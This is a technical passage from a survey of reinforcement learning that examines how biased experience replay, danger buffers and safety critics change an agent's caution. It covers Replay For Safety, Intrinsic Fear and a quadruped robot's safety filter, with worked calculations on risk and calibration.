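Prioritised replay unintentionally exaggerates the risk of a wet road, and several later fixes try to undo this. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) deliberately exaggerates risk by replaying the bad outcomes of unpredictable actions more often than they occur. It does not correct for this with importance weights, so the agent learns to avoid those actions.

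### Drawing an action more often versus drawing its bad outcomes more often

A replay rule determines how often the agent replays each state-action pair and which of the pair's recorded outcomes it learns from. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof call these effects between-group allocation and within-group self-selection. In a table-based learner, only within-group self-selection changes the agent's final learned values.

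To see why, let T(i) be the target of transition i. Once learning has settled, the table entry for a pair is the average of its targets, weighted by how often the sampler draws them:

Q(s, a) = Σ q(i) T(i) / Σ q(i)

Both sums run over the stored transitions in which the agent took action a in state s. If the sampler draws every one of them ten times as often, the factor of ten cancels, and the entry is still the plain mean of the targets, as under uniform sampling. Drawing a state-action pair more often only changes how quickly its entry settles, as long as the sampler keeps drawing the other pairs.

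Drawing bad outcomes more often is different. Suppose an action pays +2 with probability 0.99 and −100, for a crash, with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0.98, so an agent that maximises the mean prefers it to an alternative worth 0. If the sampler draws the crashes ten times as often and leaves the other outcomes alone, the learned mean is

(0.99 × 2 − 10 × 0.01 × 100) / (0.99 + 10 × 0.01) = −8.02 / 1.09 ≈ −7.4

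and the agent chooses the alternative.

| What the sampler draws more often | Crashes among the draws of this action | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform sampling) | 1% | 0.98 |
| Every outcome of the action, 10 times | 1% | 0.98 |
| Crashes only, 2 times | 2.0% | −0.02 |
| Crashes only, 10 times | 9.2% | −7.4 |
| Crashes only, 555 times | 85% | −84.6 |

Even doubling the crashes reverses the choice. The factor of 555 comes from the earlier example, in which 200 violations filled a tenth of every batch.

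When each crash is replayed ten times as often as other transitions, the agent learns the correct values for a different problem, the effective problem, in which the action ends in a crash 9.2% of the time. For this single decision, raising the penalty from −100 to about −934 would have the same effect. The distortion compounds over several decisions. Ten such steps in a row carry a 9.6% chance of a crash in reality, but a 62% chance in the effective problem. An agent trained this way may therefore refuse a long route with a small hazard at each step, even if the route is worth taking.

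The same mechanism can make an agent reckless, as with the rare prize in the previous section. In TwoChains, another test by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, a safe branch gives a reward of 1 after eleven steps, and a risky branch gives 80 with probability 1% after two steps. The risky branch's expected reward is therefore only 0.8. Averaged over training, agents with ordinary prioritised replay reached a goal in 19% of test episodes and had an average reward of 0.84. Both figures would be expected if the agents took the risky branch about four times in five. Agents with uniform sampling reached a goal in 66% of test episodes and had an average reward of 0.94. By the end of training, the two methods had the same success rate.

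Hindsight experience replay, a technique for tasks with many possible goals, relabels a stored step as if the agent had been aiming for a state it later reached, so the replayed data favors successful outcomes. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that this can make the agent overestimate an action's value in a random environment, but introduces no bias in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias with importance sampling and reports higher success rates in a range of random environments.

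Replay is also limited as a safety tool when outcomes are deterministic. If an action always has the same outcome, replay has no worse outcomes to favour. In a table-based learner, replaying a predictable crash a thousand times teaches the agent the correct value of the action that causes it sooner, but does not make the learned policy more cautious.

### The replay rule in *Replay For Safety*

Szlak and Shamir's agent keeps a table of values. In each iteration it takes a real step in the environment with probability 1 − v, or replays a stored transition with probability v, and updates the table either way. The probability of replaying a particular transition is a product of three factors:

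w(s, a, s′, r) = [Var(s, a) / Σ Var] × [e^(−βr) / Σ e^(−βr′)] × [1 / L(s, a, r)]

Var(s, a) is the variance of the immediate rewards the agent has received for the pair (s, a), and the sum in the denominator runs over all pairs. The exponential factor favours low rewards within a pair, and does so more strongly when β is larger. L(s, a, r) is the number of different next states the agent has seen after that pair and reward, so each of them is equally likely.

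The sum of exponentials counts each distinct reward seen for the pair once, regardless of how often it occurred. Even at β = 0, the rule would therefore draw the crash in the example above half the time, 50 times its real frequency. At β = 5, the value used in the experiments, a reward of −100 gets e^510 times the weight of a reward of +2, so the agent practically always replays the crash. After a single faulty sensor reading of −1,000, the agent would likewise practically always replay that reading instead of the pair's other outcomes.

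The variance factor favours whole state-action pairs, which should not change the solution a tabular learner reaches. It matters here because the agent also learns from real steps, which show outcomes at their true frequencies. The more often a pair is replayed, the larger the biased share of its training data. The variance factor therefore controls how strongly the exponential factor's pessimism affects each pair.

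Szlak and Shamir write the resulting mixture as an effective distribution over next states and rewards. With p for the true probability of an outcome and W(s, a) for the share of all replay draws that go to the pair, it is

p̃(s′, r | s, a) = [(1 − v) p(s′, r | s, a) + v w(s, a, s′, r)] / [(1 − v) + v W(s, a)]

Summing this distribution over rewards gives the effective transition probabilities, and the effective reward for a transition is the average of r under the same distribution. The agent learns as if these were the environment's true transition probabilities and rewards.

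The formula leaves out how often the agent visits the pair on real steps, because the derivation replaces that frequency with a sum that equals 1. Suppose v = 0.5 and a pair receives 10% of the replay draws but only 1% of the real steps. By the published formula, replay supplies 9% of the pair's training data. With the frequency of real visits included, the share is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 91%. The bias is in the direction Szlak and Shamir describe, but replay supplies a much larger share of the training data for rarely visited pairs than the formula gives.

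### Why the learning converges

In a companion paper, *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021), Szlak and Shamir proved that table-based Q-learning with uniform replay converges to the optimal values. *Replay For Safety* extends the argument to biased replay. The learned table converges with probability 1 if the replay probabilities converge to fixed values and the agent keeps trying every action in every state that it visits infinitely often, while its policy gradually becomes greedy.

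The proof treats one round of expected updates as an operator H, which turns a table Q into a new one:

HQ(s, a) = Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) × [R̃(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, b)]

R̃ is the effective reward, and the maximum is over the actions b. Because the effective probabilities add up to 1, applying H to two tables shrinks the largest gap between their entries to at most γ times its previous size. H therefore leaves only one table unchanged, and repeated updates converge to it. While the replay probabilities are still changing, the operator differs slightly from its final form. Szlak and Shamir treat this difference as an extra noise term that shrinks to zero, and extend a standard convergence result to cover it. If the effective distribution includes the visiting frequencies, these must converge as well.

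The theorem guarantees that the agent solves the effective problem, but not that the solution is safe. A negative β, which favours the highest rewards, would satisfy the same conditions and produce a risk-seeking policy.

A separate theorem deals with caution. It covers the case in which one state-action pair accounts for nearly all the reward variance in the environment, so that nearly all replay goes to that pair and, within it, to the lowest reward. The pair's value then approaches

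(1 − v) × (ordinary target) + v × (target after the worst reward)

Suppose the action with the 1% crash risk is this pair, and no later rewards follow. At v = 0.5 its value is 0.5 × 0.98 − 0.5 × 100, or about −49.5. Any v above 1% makes the agent prefer the alternative worth 0. In general, the agent switches to another action if replay lowers the risky action's value by more than its original advantage. With no later rewards, replay lowers the value by v times the difference between the mean reward and the worst reward.

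Real environments rarely have only one unpredictable action. If five pairs are equally variable, each gets a fifth of the replay, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the policy changes.

### The two grid-world experiments

Szlak and Shamir tested the rule on two small grids in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. They set v = 0.5 and β = 5 and trained the agent for 50,000 episodes, each starting in a random cell.

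The first grid has 20 cells and deterministic moves. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 150. Certain moves on the direct route give +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, and every other move gives −1. The risky moves have a mean reward of +20, so ordinary Q-learning took the direct route. The agent with biased replay went around the risky moves.

The rewards for all other moves have zero variance, so the agent replayed only the risky moves, and almost every replayed reward was −100. If replayed experience makes up a share ρ of the training data, the learned mean reward of a risky move is 20 − 120ρ. This falls below −1, the reward for an ordinary move, when ρ exceeds 17.5%.

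The second grid has 24 cells and a cliff between the start and the goal. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, -12 for a fall, and -1 for every other move. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in a random direction, except that moves into the goal always succeed. The Q-learning agent walked along the edge, while the agent with biased replay took a longer path farther from the cliff.

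If all four random directions are equally likely, a move along the edge ends in a fall 2.5% of the time, and a move straight off the cliff does so 92.5% of the time. The corresponding variances are 2.9 and 8.4, so the rule replays moves off the cliff almost three times as much as moves along the edge, although an agent hardly needs more training to avoid stepping off.

Szlak and Shamir compared their method with two older ones. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule from 2002 multiplies positive TD errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, so negative errors count for more. For the action with the 1% crash risk, κ = 0.82 gives negative errors ten times the weight of positive ones and yields the same value, −7.4, as tenfold replay of crashes. The rule produced a safe route in the first grid. On the cliff, Szlak and Shamir tried every κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 500,000 episodes, and none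 worked because the agent either walked along the edge or jumped off at once.

They suspect that the wide spread of TD errors in the cliff grid makes it hard to balance caution against return. The asymmetric rule applies to every surprise, including a harmless slip in the middle of the grid, which may matter too. With enough pessimism, the goal can seem out of reach, and a quick fall then looks better than many more steps. The replay rule makes no use of harmless slips because their immediate reward is always −1 and so has no variance.

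Gaskett's 2003 worst-case method had the opposite results, finding a safe path beside the cliff but not around the risky rewards. Szlak and Shamir argue that no worst-case criterion can succeed in the grid with risky rewards, because each move there can lead to only one place. This is true if the worst case covers only where the agent ends up. If it also covered the reward, each risky move would count as −100 and the agent would avoid it.

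Biased replay was the only one of the three methods that found a safe route in both grids, but the evidence is thin. The results show the final policy as an arrow in each cell and don't include counts of falls or measured returns. Szlak and Shamir did not test the trained agents under changed conditions, such as more frequent slipping, so robustness is only predicted from the effective problem. The theorem on caution doesn't cover either grid, because several pairs share the variance in both.

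### Variance as a measure of danger

An action that always ends in a crash has zero variance, so the agent never replays it. This is harmless when values are stored in a table, because the agent learns the correct value from real steps alone. It works less well when the goal is to keep rare failures in a neural network's training data.

The rule can also make the agent avoid harmless variation. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 or 110 with equal probability, and another always gives 50. Neither action is dangerous, and the first has the higher mean reward, 60. But if extra replay of the 10 outcome makes up half the training data and ordinary experience makes up the rest, the learned mean for the first action drops to 35 and the agent chooses the certain 50.

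Extra replay depends only on the variance of the immediate reward. A turn onto an icy road may give the same reward every time but lead to a crash three steps later. The variance then appears at the crash, so the turn gets no extra replay. Ordinary updates can still carry the lower value of the later states back to the turn. A rule based on the variance of the whole target would directly increase replay of such turns, but errors in the value estimates would also affect what it replays.

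### What changes with a neural network

If a network's shared parameters cannot match every state-action pair's mean target, the sampling rates affect how the errors are distributed across pairs. As an extreme case, suppose a network can give only one value to two pairs whose correct values are 0 and −10. With equal sampling, it learns −5. If the dangerous pair is sampled nine times as often as the harmless one, it learns −9, so the harmless pair's estimate is close to the dangerous pair's correct value.

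Drawing a pair more often can therefore change the policy even when its outcomes are sampled in the right proportion. In Saxena and Scheinker's gridworld, errors were smaller in the rare region but larger in the main room. Panahi and colleagues attribute a similar distortion to frequent replay of a rewarded final step, which led to overestimated values for nearby states. Whether this effect on other states improves safety depends on which situations the network treats as similar. Caution learned at one icy corner may help at another, or it may make the car stop on a dry road.

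In continuous environments, the buffer seldom contains two transitions with exactly the same state and action, so each pair usually has only one recorded outcome. But the network learns an average over similar transitions, and drawing crashes more often still gives bad outcomes too much weight in that average. To avoid this, a replay rule has to select transitions by situation, as Keijzer's does, and not by outcome.

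Szlak and Shamir's convergence proof does not carry over to neural networks, because it relies on updates that bring any two tables closer together, and fitting a network can break this property. Their experiments did not include a network.

### Compared with choosing a risk-averse objective

Researchers can also build caution into the agent's objective. A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. According to *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021), this equals the mean after changing the probabilities in the least favourable way that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely.

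A replay rule can therefore be read as a level of risk aversion. Tenfold replay raised the chance of sampling a crash from 1% to 9.2%, which gave a value of −7.4. CVaR gives the same value when α is about 11%, so for this decision the agent behaves as if it were using the average of only the worst 11% of outcomes.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the formula for the entropic risk measure, which uses the same kind of exponential as Szlak and Shamir's rule:

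ERM(X) = −(1/λ) log E[e^(−λX)]

As λ approaches 0, this becomes the mean, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst outcome (*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, 2025). Unlike the replay rule, it weights each outcome by its real probability, so a rarer crash has less influence.

| Criterion, applied to the action with the 1% crash risk | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 |
| Expected worst of two independent outcomes | −0.03 |
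| Crashes drawn ten times as often | −7.4 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.037 | −7.6 |
| Expected worst of ten independent outcomes | −7.8 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −8.2 |
| Biased replay in the theorem's limiting case, v = 0.5 | −49.5 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 5 | −99.1 |
| Worst case | −100 |

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) relates CVaR to robustness against errors in the model of the environment. CVaR is a worst-case mean over changed probabilities, so it suits an agent whose original probabilities may be wrong. Tenfold replay can similarly protect an agent when crashes are more likely than they were in training. The action is a bad choice whenever the real chance of a crash exceeds 2 in 102, or just under 2%. If the agent trained at 1% but then drives on a wetter road at 5%, avoiding the action prevents an average loss of 3.1 per decision. If the risk stays at 1%, the agent gives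 up an average gain of 0.98 each time. Replay does not protect it from a hazard that never appeared in the buffer.

Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, tested an explicitly risk-averse objective, including when the training simulator was wrong. For each state and action, their method samples N possible next states and builds the target from a mixture of their average and worst values. Averaged over many updates, this optimises a well-defined risk measure. They applied it to a simulated underwater robot that had to collect and transmit data while risking destruction at every step. On 300 new environments, worse-than-average outcomes were closer to the average with N = 2. When the training simulator was wrong, N = 2 also improved the average itself. This is direct evidence of robustness, which *Replay For Safety* does not provide.

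The method needs several independent next states for the same state and action, which a simulator can supply but an ordinary replay buffer usually can't. The main practical advantage of biased replay is its simplicity, since it works with one recorded outcome at a time and leaves the update rule unchanged.

The drawback is that nobody chooses the resulting objective directly. Delétang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of Mihatsch and Neuneier's asymmetric rule, which produces cautious policies but does not correspond formally to the exponential criterion of classical risk-sensitive control. They derive an update rule that does. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) shows that applying a utility function to TD errors in effect transforms the rewards and transition probabilities. Biased replay changes the effective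 problem in a similar way. In both cases, we can work out afterwards which problem the agent solved, but the answer depends on the environment's details.

With biased replay, the agent's caution also depends on its progress. Suppose violations fill a tenth of each batch and their number in a buffer of about a million transitions drops from 200 to 100. The sampler then draws each violation 1,111 times as often as a routine transition, up from 555 times, so the agent becomes more pessimistic as it becomes safer. CVaR, by contrast, never overweights an outcome by more than a fixed factor of 1/α. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* warns that frequent collisions early in training can lead to an overly conservative policy. Its remedy is to take half of each batch from sequences that end in a collision, so the overstatement of risk grows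 as real collisions become rare. To keep the level of caution steady, a designer would have to fix the factor by which violations are over-represented and let their share of the batch vary.

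## Separate buffers for safe and dangerous experience

Biased replay can only sample crashes that are still in the buffer, and a first-in-first-out buffer loses them once the agent drives well. Some designs therefore store dangerous experience separately. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues first circulated one such design, Intrinsic Fear, in 2016 and describe it in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018).

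### How a Q-network forgets a catastrophe

A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so training it on safe driving can make its estimates for crashes less accurate if it no longer replays those crashes. Researchers call any such loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

Lipton and colleagues argue that a larger penalty does not help, because the penalty is lost when the replay buffer discards the transitions that contain it. Keeping every transition only delays the problem. If an agent crashes 200 times in its first million steps and never again, crashes fall from 0.02% of its data to 0.0002% after 100 million steps. The policy can then drift back towards crashing.

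Lipton and colleagues built a toy task, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs, but going past either end is a catastrophe and ends the episode. A single threshold solves the task if the player moves right when below it and left when above it. A DQN with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly learned a good policy. As training continued, it collapsed into a policy that always moves right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 moves. They attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward, which keeps rising until just before the fall.

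The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pole can fall to either side, and the cart can run off either end of the track. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of failures per step.

### The fear model and its two buffers

An agent with Intrinsic Fear trains a second network, the fear model F(s), to estimate the probability that a catastrophe will follow state s within a few steps. This number of steps, k, is called the fear radius. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent copies the last k states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all of its states go into the danger buffer. After every step, the agent updates the fear model on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with danger states labeled 1 and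 safe states labeled 0. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep every state added to it.

The Q-network still samples uniformly from its ordinary replay buffer. Only its target changes:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r − λ. Large fear factors made training less stable, so Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero.

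Information about past crashes therefore reaches the Q-network through the target, and the sampler does not have to draw old crashes more often. If the policy drifts back towards the edge of the hill, the agent stores new transitions near the edge. The target for each one includes the penalty as soon as the transition enters a batch, so the agent can turn back before it falls again.

This works only if the danger buffer reaches back far enough into the states leading up to a failure. With a fear radius of 5 in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model output a non-zero probability only during the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. In the successful runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the Q-network gradually. Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20 for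 this task. However, a larger radius also labels more harmless states as dangerous. In an episode that fails after 30 steps, a radius of 20 puts two thirds of the states into the danger buffer.

The labels also depend on how the agent behaved. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which the agent can reach a catastrophe in a few steps, but the buffers record whether a catastrophe followed. A player who walks up to the edge and turns back in time adds that position to the safe buffer, even though a catastrophe was only a few steps away. The fear model therefore learns how often past policies failed from a state, and a more skilful policy might face a much lower risk there.

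### How much return the penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty does little harm if the best policy rarely comes near danger. Let η be the average reward per step, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Write π* for the best policy in the original problem and π̃ for the best policy in the penalised one. If π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then

η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

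The penalty is at most λ and applies to at most a fraction ε of π*'s steps, so π* scores at least η(π*) − λε in the penalised problem. The policy π̃ is optimal in that problem, so it scores at least as much. Removing the penalty cannot lower its score, so η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the value in Adventure Seeker, it could be as high as 0.4, out of a maximum reward of 1. The assumption behind the bound also may not hold in that task, because reward is highest near the top and a player 0.04 below the edge can reach it in four moves. If the best policy stays that close, it spends most of its time in the danger zone and the bound no longer gives any guarantee. Even so, caution reduces reward only slightly, since standing at 0.90 instead of 0.96 gives up 0.06 per step.

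A second theorem covers a fear model with errors. The loss from using such a model shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The proof bounds the model's error rate by 3,200 times (V + log(1/δ))/N, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of the classifier's flexibility, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With V = 1,000 and a million examples, the bound is about 3.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that the examples follow the distribution of states that the agent visits, which is not the case when half the examples in each batch are dangerous.

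### Results on toy tasks and Atari

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with Intrinsic Fear stopped falling within 14 attempts. In Cart-Pole such agents also did far better than plain DQN. On three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5:

| Game | Reward compared with DQN | Lives lost compared with DQN |
|---|---|---|
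| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Seaquest | Higher | About the same |
| Freeway | DQN never scored; the agent with fear learned to cross the road | No figure in the text |

The Seaquest result shows why reward should not be treated as a measure of safety. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a region where it could trade lives for points. The improvement on Freeway probably has little to do with forgetting, because the plain DQN never succeeded at that game. The penalty helped by giving the agent something to learn from before it scored its first point. None of the experiments removed the long-term danger buffer while keeping the penalty, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the buffer.

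Lipton and colleagues also tried drawing catastrophic states more often when updating the network, but this did no better than plain DQN. They concluded that a danger zone seems to be necessary. This is plausible, since an agent can learn more from the steps near a crash than from the crash itself. But they give no scores or sampling rates for this test, so it is weak evidence against safety-weighted sampling rules that also favour the steps before a crash.

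### A two-buffer safety critic for a four-legged robot

Ten years after the first version of Intrinsic Fear, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses two buffers to train a safety critic for a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The robot's policy learns with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that trains on fresh data, so only the safety critic uses replay.

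The critic computes a score h from the state and the proposed action. A sigmoid function turns h into the probability that the episode will not end in a failure, such as a fall, during the next H steps. States followed by H safe steps go into a safe buffer and the others into an unsafe buffer. The loss weights each unsafe example by 0.95^n, where n is the number of steps until the failure, because a more distant failure is weaker evidence that the state was already bad. The weight is 0.28 at 25 steps. Other terms in the loss discourage sudden drops in h between safe steps and keep the critic smooth.

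Each batch takes 20% of its examples from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one, even when the robot rarely falls. Five critics with different starting parameters train on these batches. The final estimate is the CVaR of their five estimates with a 40% tail, which is the average of the two most pessimistic. The spread of the five estimates, σ, serves as a measure of uncertainty.

Before each action, a filter checks how fast the score would drop. The score after the action must satisfy

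h(next) ≥ h(now) − 0.5 × (h(now) − 0.5)

so the robot may lose at most half of its distance to the safety margin of 0.5 in one step. From a score of 2.5, the next score must be at least 1.5. The filter approximates the critic by a straight line around the proposed action u₀, which turns the requirement into a · u ≥ c, where a is the gradient of the score with respect to the action. If u₀ meets it, the robot carries out u₀. Otherwise the filter changes the action to

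u = u₀ + a × (c − a · u₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/1000)

This is the smallest push in the direction that raises the score fastest. A larger σ weakens the push, which is odd for a safety filter because the critics disagree most in unfamiliar states. The effect is small in practice, since the push shrinks by only 0.1% when ‖a‖ and σ both equal 1. The policy's loss includes a penalty for proposing actions that the filter has to change.

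The researchers trained the robot on flat ground and tested it under conditions it had not met. They added strong random noise to its actions or pushed it twice as hard as in training, on flat and on uneven terrain. The unfiltered policy collapsed under frequent action noise. An existing filter, based on a neural control barrier function (a learned test of whether the next step stays safe), helped considerably, and the new method kept the highest success rates overall. This is evidence of robustness in the strict sense, over five random seeds. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. A horizon of 50 made the filter so cautious that returns fell and in some settings the success rate did too. (The list of settings gives a horizon of 5, at odds with that recommendation.)

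No experiment compares the two buffers with a single mixed one while keeping the rest of the system the same, so the gain could come from the longer horizon, the ensemble, the filter or the way the policy trains with it.

The researchers also compared their critic with SafeFall, a method that predicts falls of humanoid robots and cuts each trajectory into safe, ambiguous and unsafe parts at fixed points:

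| | Two-buffer critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning before a failure, flat ground | 30.0 | 12.1 |
| Steps of warning before a failure, uneven ground | 24.8 | 16.8 |

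The two-buffer critic missed fewer failures and raised more false alarms, as expected from a network trained on 80% unsafe examples. On flat ground its average warning came 30 steps ahead, earlier than even a 25-step horizon calls for, which also suggests that it overstates risk. These figures need some caution because both methods' reported accuracy on flat ground in the same comparison is about 62%, while the error rates in the table imply more than 80%.

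### What a fixed batch ratio does to a probability

According to the paper on the four-legged robot, continued replay of unsafe examples helps maintain calibration. A critic is well calibrated if, for example, failures follow in 10% of the cases it rates at 10% risk. The paper contains no measurement of calibration. Replaying old failures can keep a network from forgetting them, but a fixed batch ratio by itself makes the probabilities wrong.

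Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Let π be the true share of unsafe states and ρ their share in the training batches. For a state x, the true odds of danger are

[P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] × π/(1 − π)

The sampler changes how often each class appears but leaves the states within each class alone. The first factor therefore stays the same, and the critic learns

[P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] × ρ/(1 − ρ)

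Dividing one by the other shows that training inflates the odds by the factor

K = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 − π)/π]

If half of each batch is unsafe but the true share is 1%, K = 1 × 99 = 99. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by 99 gives odds of 0.091, or a probability of about 8%. If 80% of each batch is unsafe, K = 4 × 99 = 396.

| Critic's output | True risk, batches 50% unsafe | True risk, batches 80% unsafe |
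|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 72% |

A state with a higher output still has a higher risk, so a critic can separate safe from dangerous states well even if it is badly calibrated.

For example, the robot's filter uses a margin of 0.5 on the score, which corresponds to an estimated 62% chance of staying safe. If 1% of states were unsafe, the real chance at that margin would be about 99.8%. (The lower weight on distant failures reduces K by a little under half at a horizon of 25 steps, which barely changes this figure.) The filter is therefore much stricter than its threshold suggests.

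### Correcting the odds

The simplest correction is to leave training unchanged and divide the critic's odds by K afterwards. This is the same as subtracting log K from the score before the sigmoid (4.6 for K = 99 and 6.0 for K = 396), and it keeps the extra emphasis on unsafe examples during training. Full importance weights in the loss also give the right odds in principle, but they cancel that emphasis. With a true unsafe share of 1% and balanced batches, the weights are 0.02 for each unsafe example and 1.98 for each safe one.

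Either way requires knowing π, which changes as the policy improves and is hard to estimate when failures are rare. With a 25-step horizon, 100 unsafe states among 10,000 may come from only four falls. There could easily have been two or six by chance. The estimated share would then be 0.5% or 1.5%, and an output of 0.9 would correspond to a risk of 4% or 12%. If the true share drops to 0.1% while the batches stay balanced, the same output corresponds to a risk of less than 1%.

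The correction also assumes that unsafe states in the buffer resemble those the robot meets now. If the unsafe buffer goes back to the start of training, it holds many falls from positions where the early policy failed but the current one might recover, and no constant can correct for this difference. A more reliable check is to set aside recent steps that the sampler never used, group them by the critic's output, and count how often failures followed in each group.

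### When overstating the risk is acceptable

Suppose that a missed failure does harm M and a false alarm does harm A. An alarm is worthwhile if the probability of failure p satisfies pM > (1 − p)A, that is, if the odds of failure exceed A/M. A critic trained on balanced batches, with an alarm threshold of 0.5, raises the alarm when the true odds exceed 1/99. This rule is optimal if a missed failure is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. For batches with 80% unsafe examples, the ratio is 396. Such ratios may be reasonable if a fall wrecks the robot and a false alarm only slows it down, in which case the critic needs no correction. It would be clearer to choose M and A first and derive the threshold from them.

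Overstated risk can also protect against a change in conditions. If the share of unsafe states rises from 1% to 20% because the robot leaves flat ground, an output corrected for the 1% share would understate the odds by a factor of about 25. The uncorrected critic, trained on batches that are 80% unsafe states, would still overstate them by a factor of 16.

The inflation does more harm when a system uses the size of the output, for instance to check a legal limit on risk or to weigh safety against reward, as Intrinsic Fear does in its Q-target. With balanced batches and a true danger share of 1%, a state with a 1% risk gets F = 0.5 and thus half of the full penalty. The inflation also weakens the guarantee from the argument behind the first theorem, because the possible loss is λ times the average of F along the best policy's path. If that policy faces a 0.1% risk in ordinary states, F is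 about 0.09 there, so the possible loss is about 0.09λ instead of 0.001λ.

The inflation may still have helped in Cart-Pole. The successful fear models often output values between 0.1 and 0.5. If dangerous states had made up 1% of the total, these outputs would have corresponded to true risks between 0.1% and 1%. A calibrated penalty on such risks might have been too small to affect what the Q-network learned.

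### Class weights in long-trained networks

The formula for K assumes that the critic learns probabilities. A large network may instead memorise its training examples, which makes the class ratio less influential. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that giving one class more weight changed image classifiers early in training, but the effect faded with further training. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not restore it.

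The usual classification loss explains why. Let m be the margin of an example, meaning its score in the direction of the correct label. For a large margin, the loss with weight w is approximately

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 99 therefore acts like requiring 4.6 more units of margin. This matters when margins are around 2 or 3. But if the network can separate all its training examples, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, and at margins of 50 the extra 4.6 hardly moves the boundary between the classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyze this effect formally in *Understanding the Role of Importance Weighting for Deep Learning*.

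In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied that the loss function causes the problem. They proposed losses that decline as a power of the margin. With a loss of w × m^(−α), a weight has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α). The weighted class then needs a margin larger by a constant factor, however long training lasts.

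Drawing a class more often has the same expected gradient as weighting it, so the argument also applies to fixed batch shares. A safety critic could still separate safe from unsafe experience perfectly, even though similar states can end well or badly, because continuous states almost never repeat exactly and a small unsafe buffer that supplies 80% of every batch is easy to memorise. The critic's outputs would then move towards 0 and 1 whatever the ratio of safe to unsafe samples, and dividing the odds by 99 would barely change an output of 0.999999. The robot's critic uses a penalty on large parameters and another on steep gradients, both with small coefficients. Without a calibration test, nobody can tell whether these penalties are strong enough to prevent the problem.

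### Which experiences to keep

A danger buffer stores experience based on how it ended. Other criteria are possible, but choosing what to keep is harder than choosing what to replay, because the designer has to guess what the agent will need later and cannot recover deleted experience. In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015) studied a robot control problem in simulation and on a real set-up. They emphasised the value of negative experiences far from what an optimal policy would do. Training could fail when the stored experiences covered too narrow a range of states and actions.

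Their later study, *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018), compared several rules for choosing which experiences to keep. It used two small tasks, with 50 training runs for each setting. One task was to swing up and balance a pendulum with a weak motor, and the other was to move a steel ball to a fixed position with four electromagnets. The standard buffer held 10,000 transitions, or 50 episodes. Exploration declined during training, as it would on a real robot that random actions might damage.

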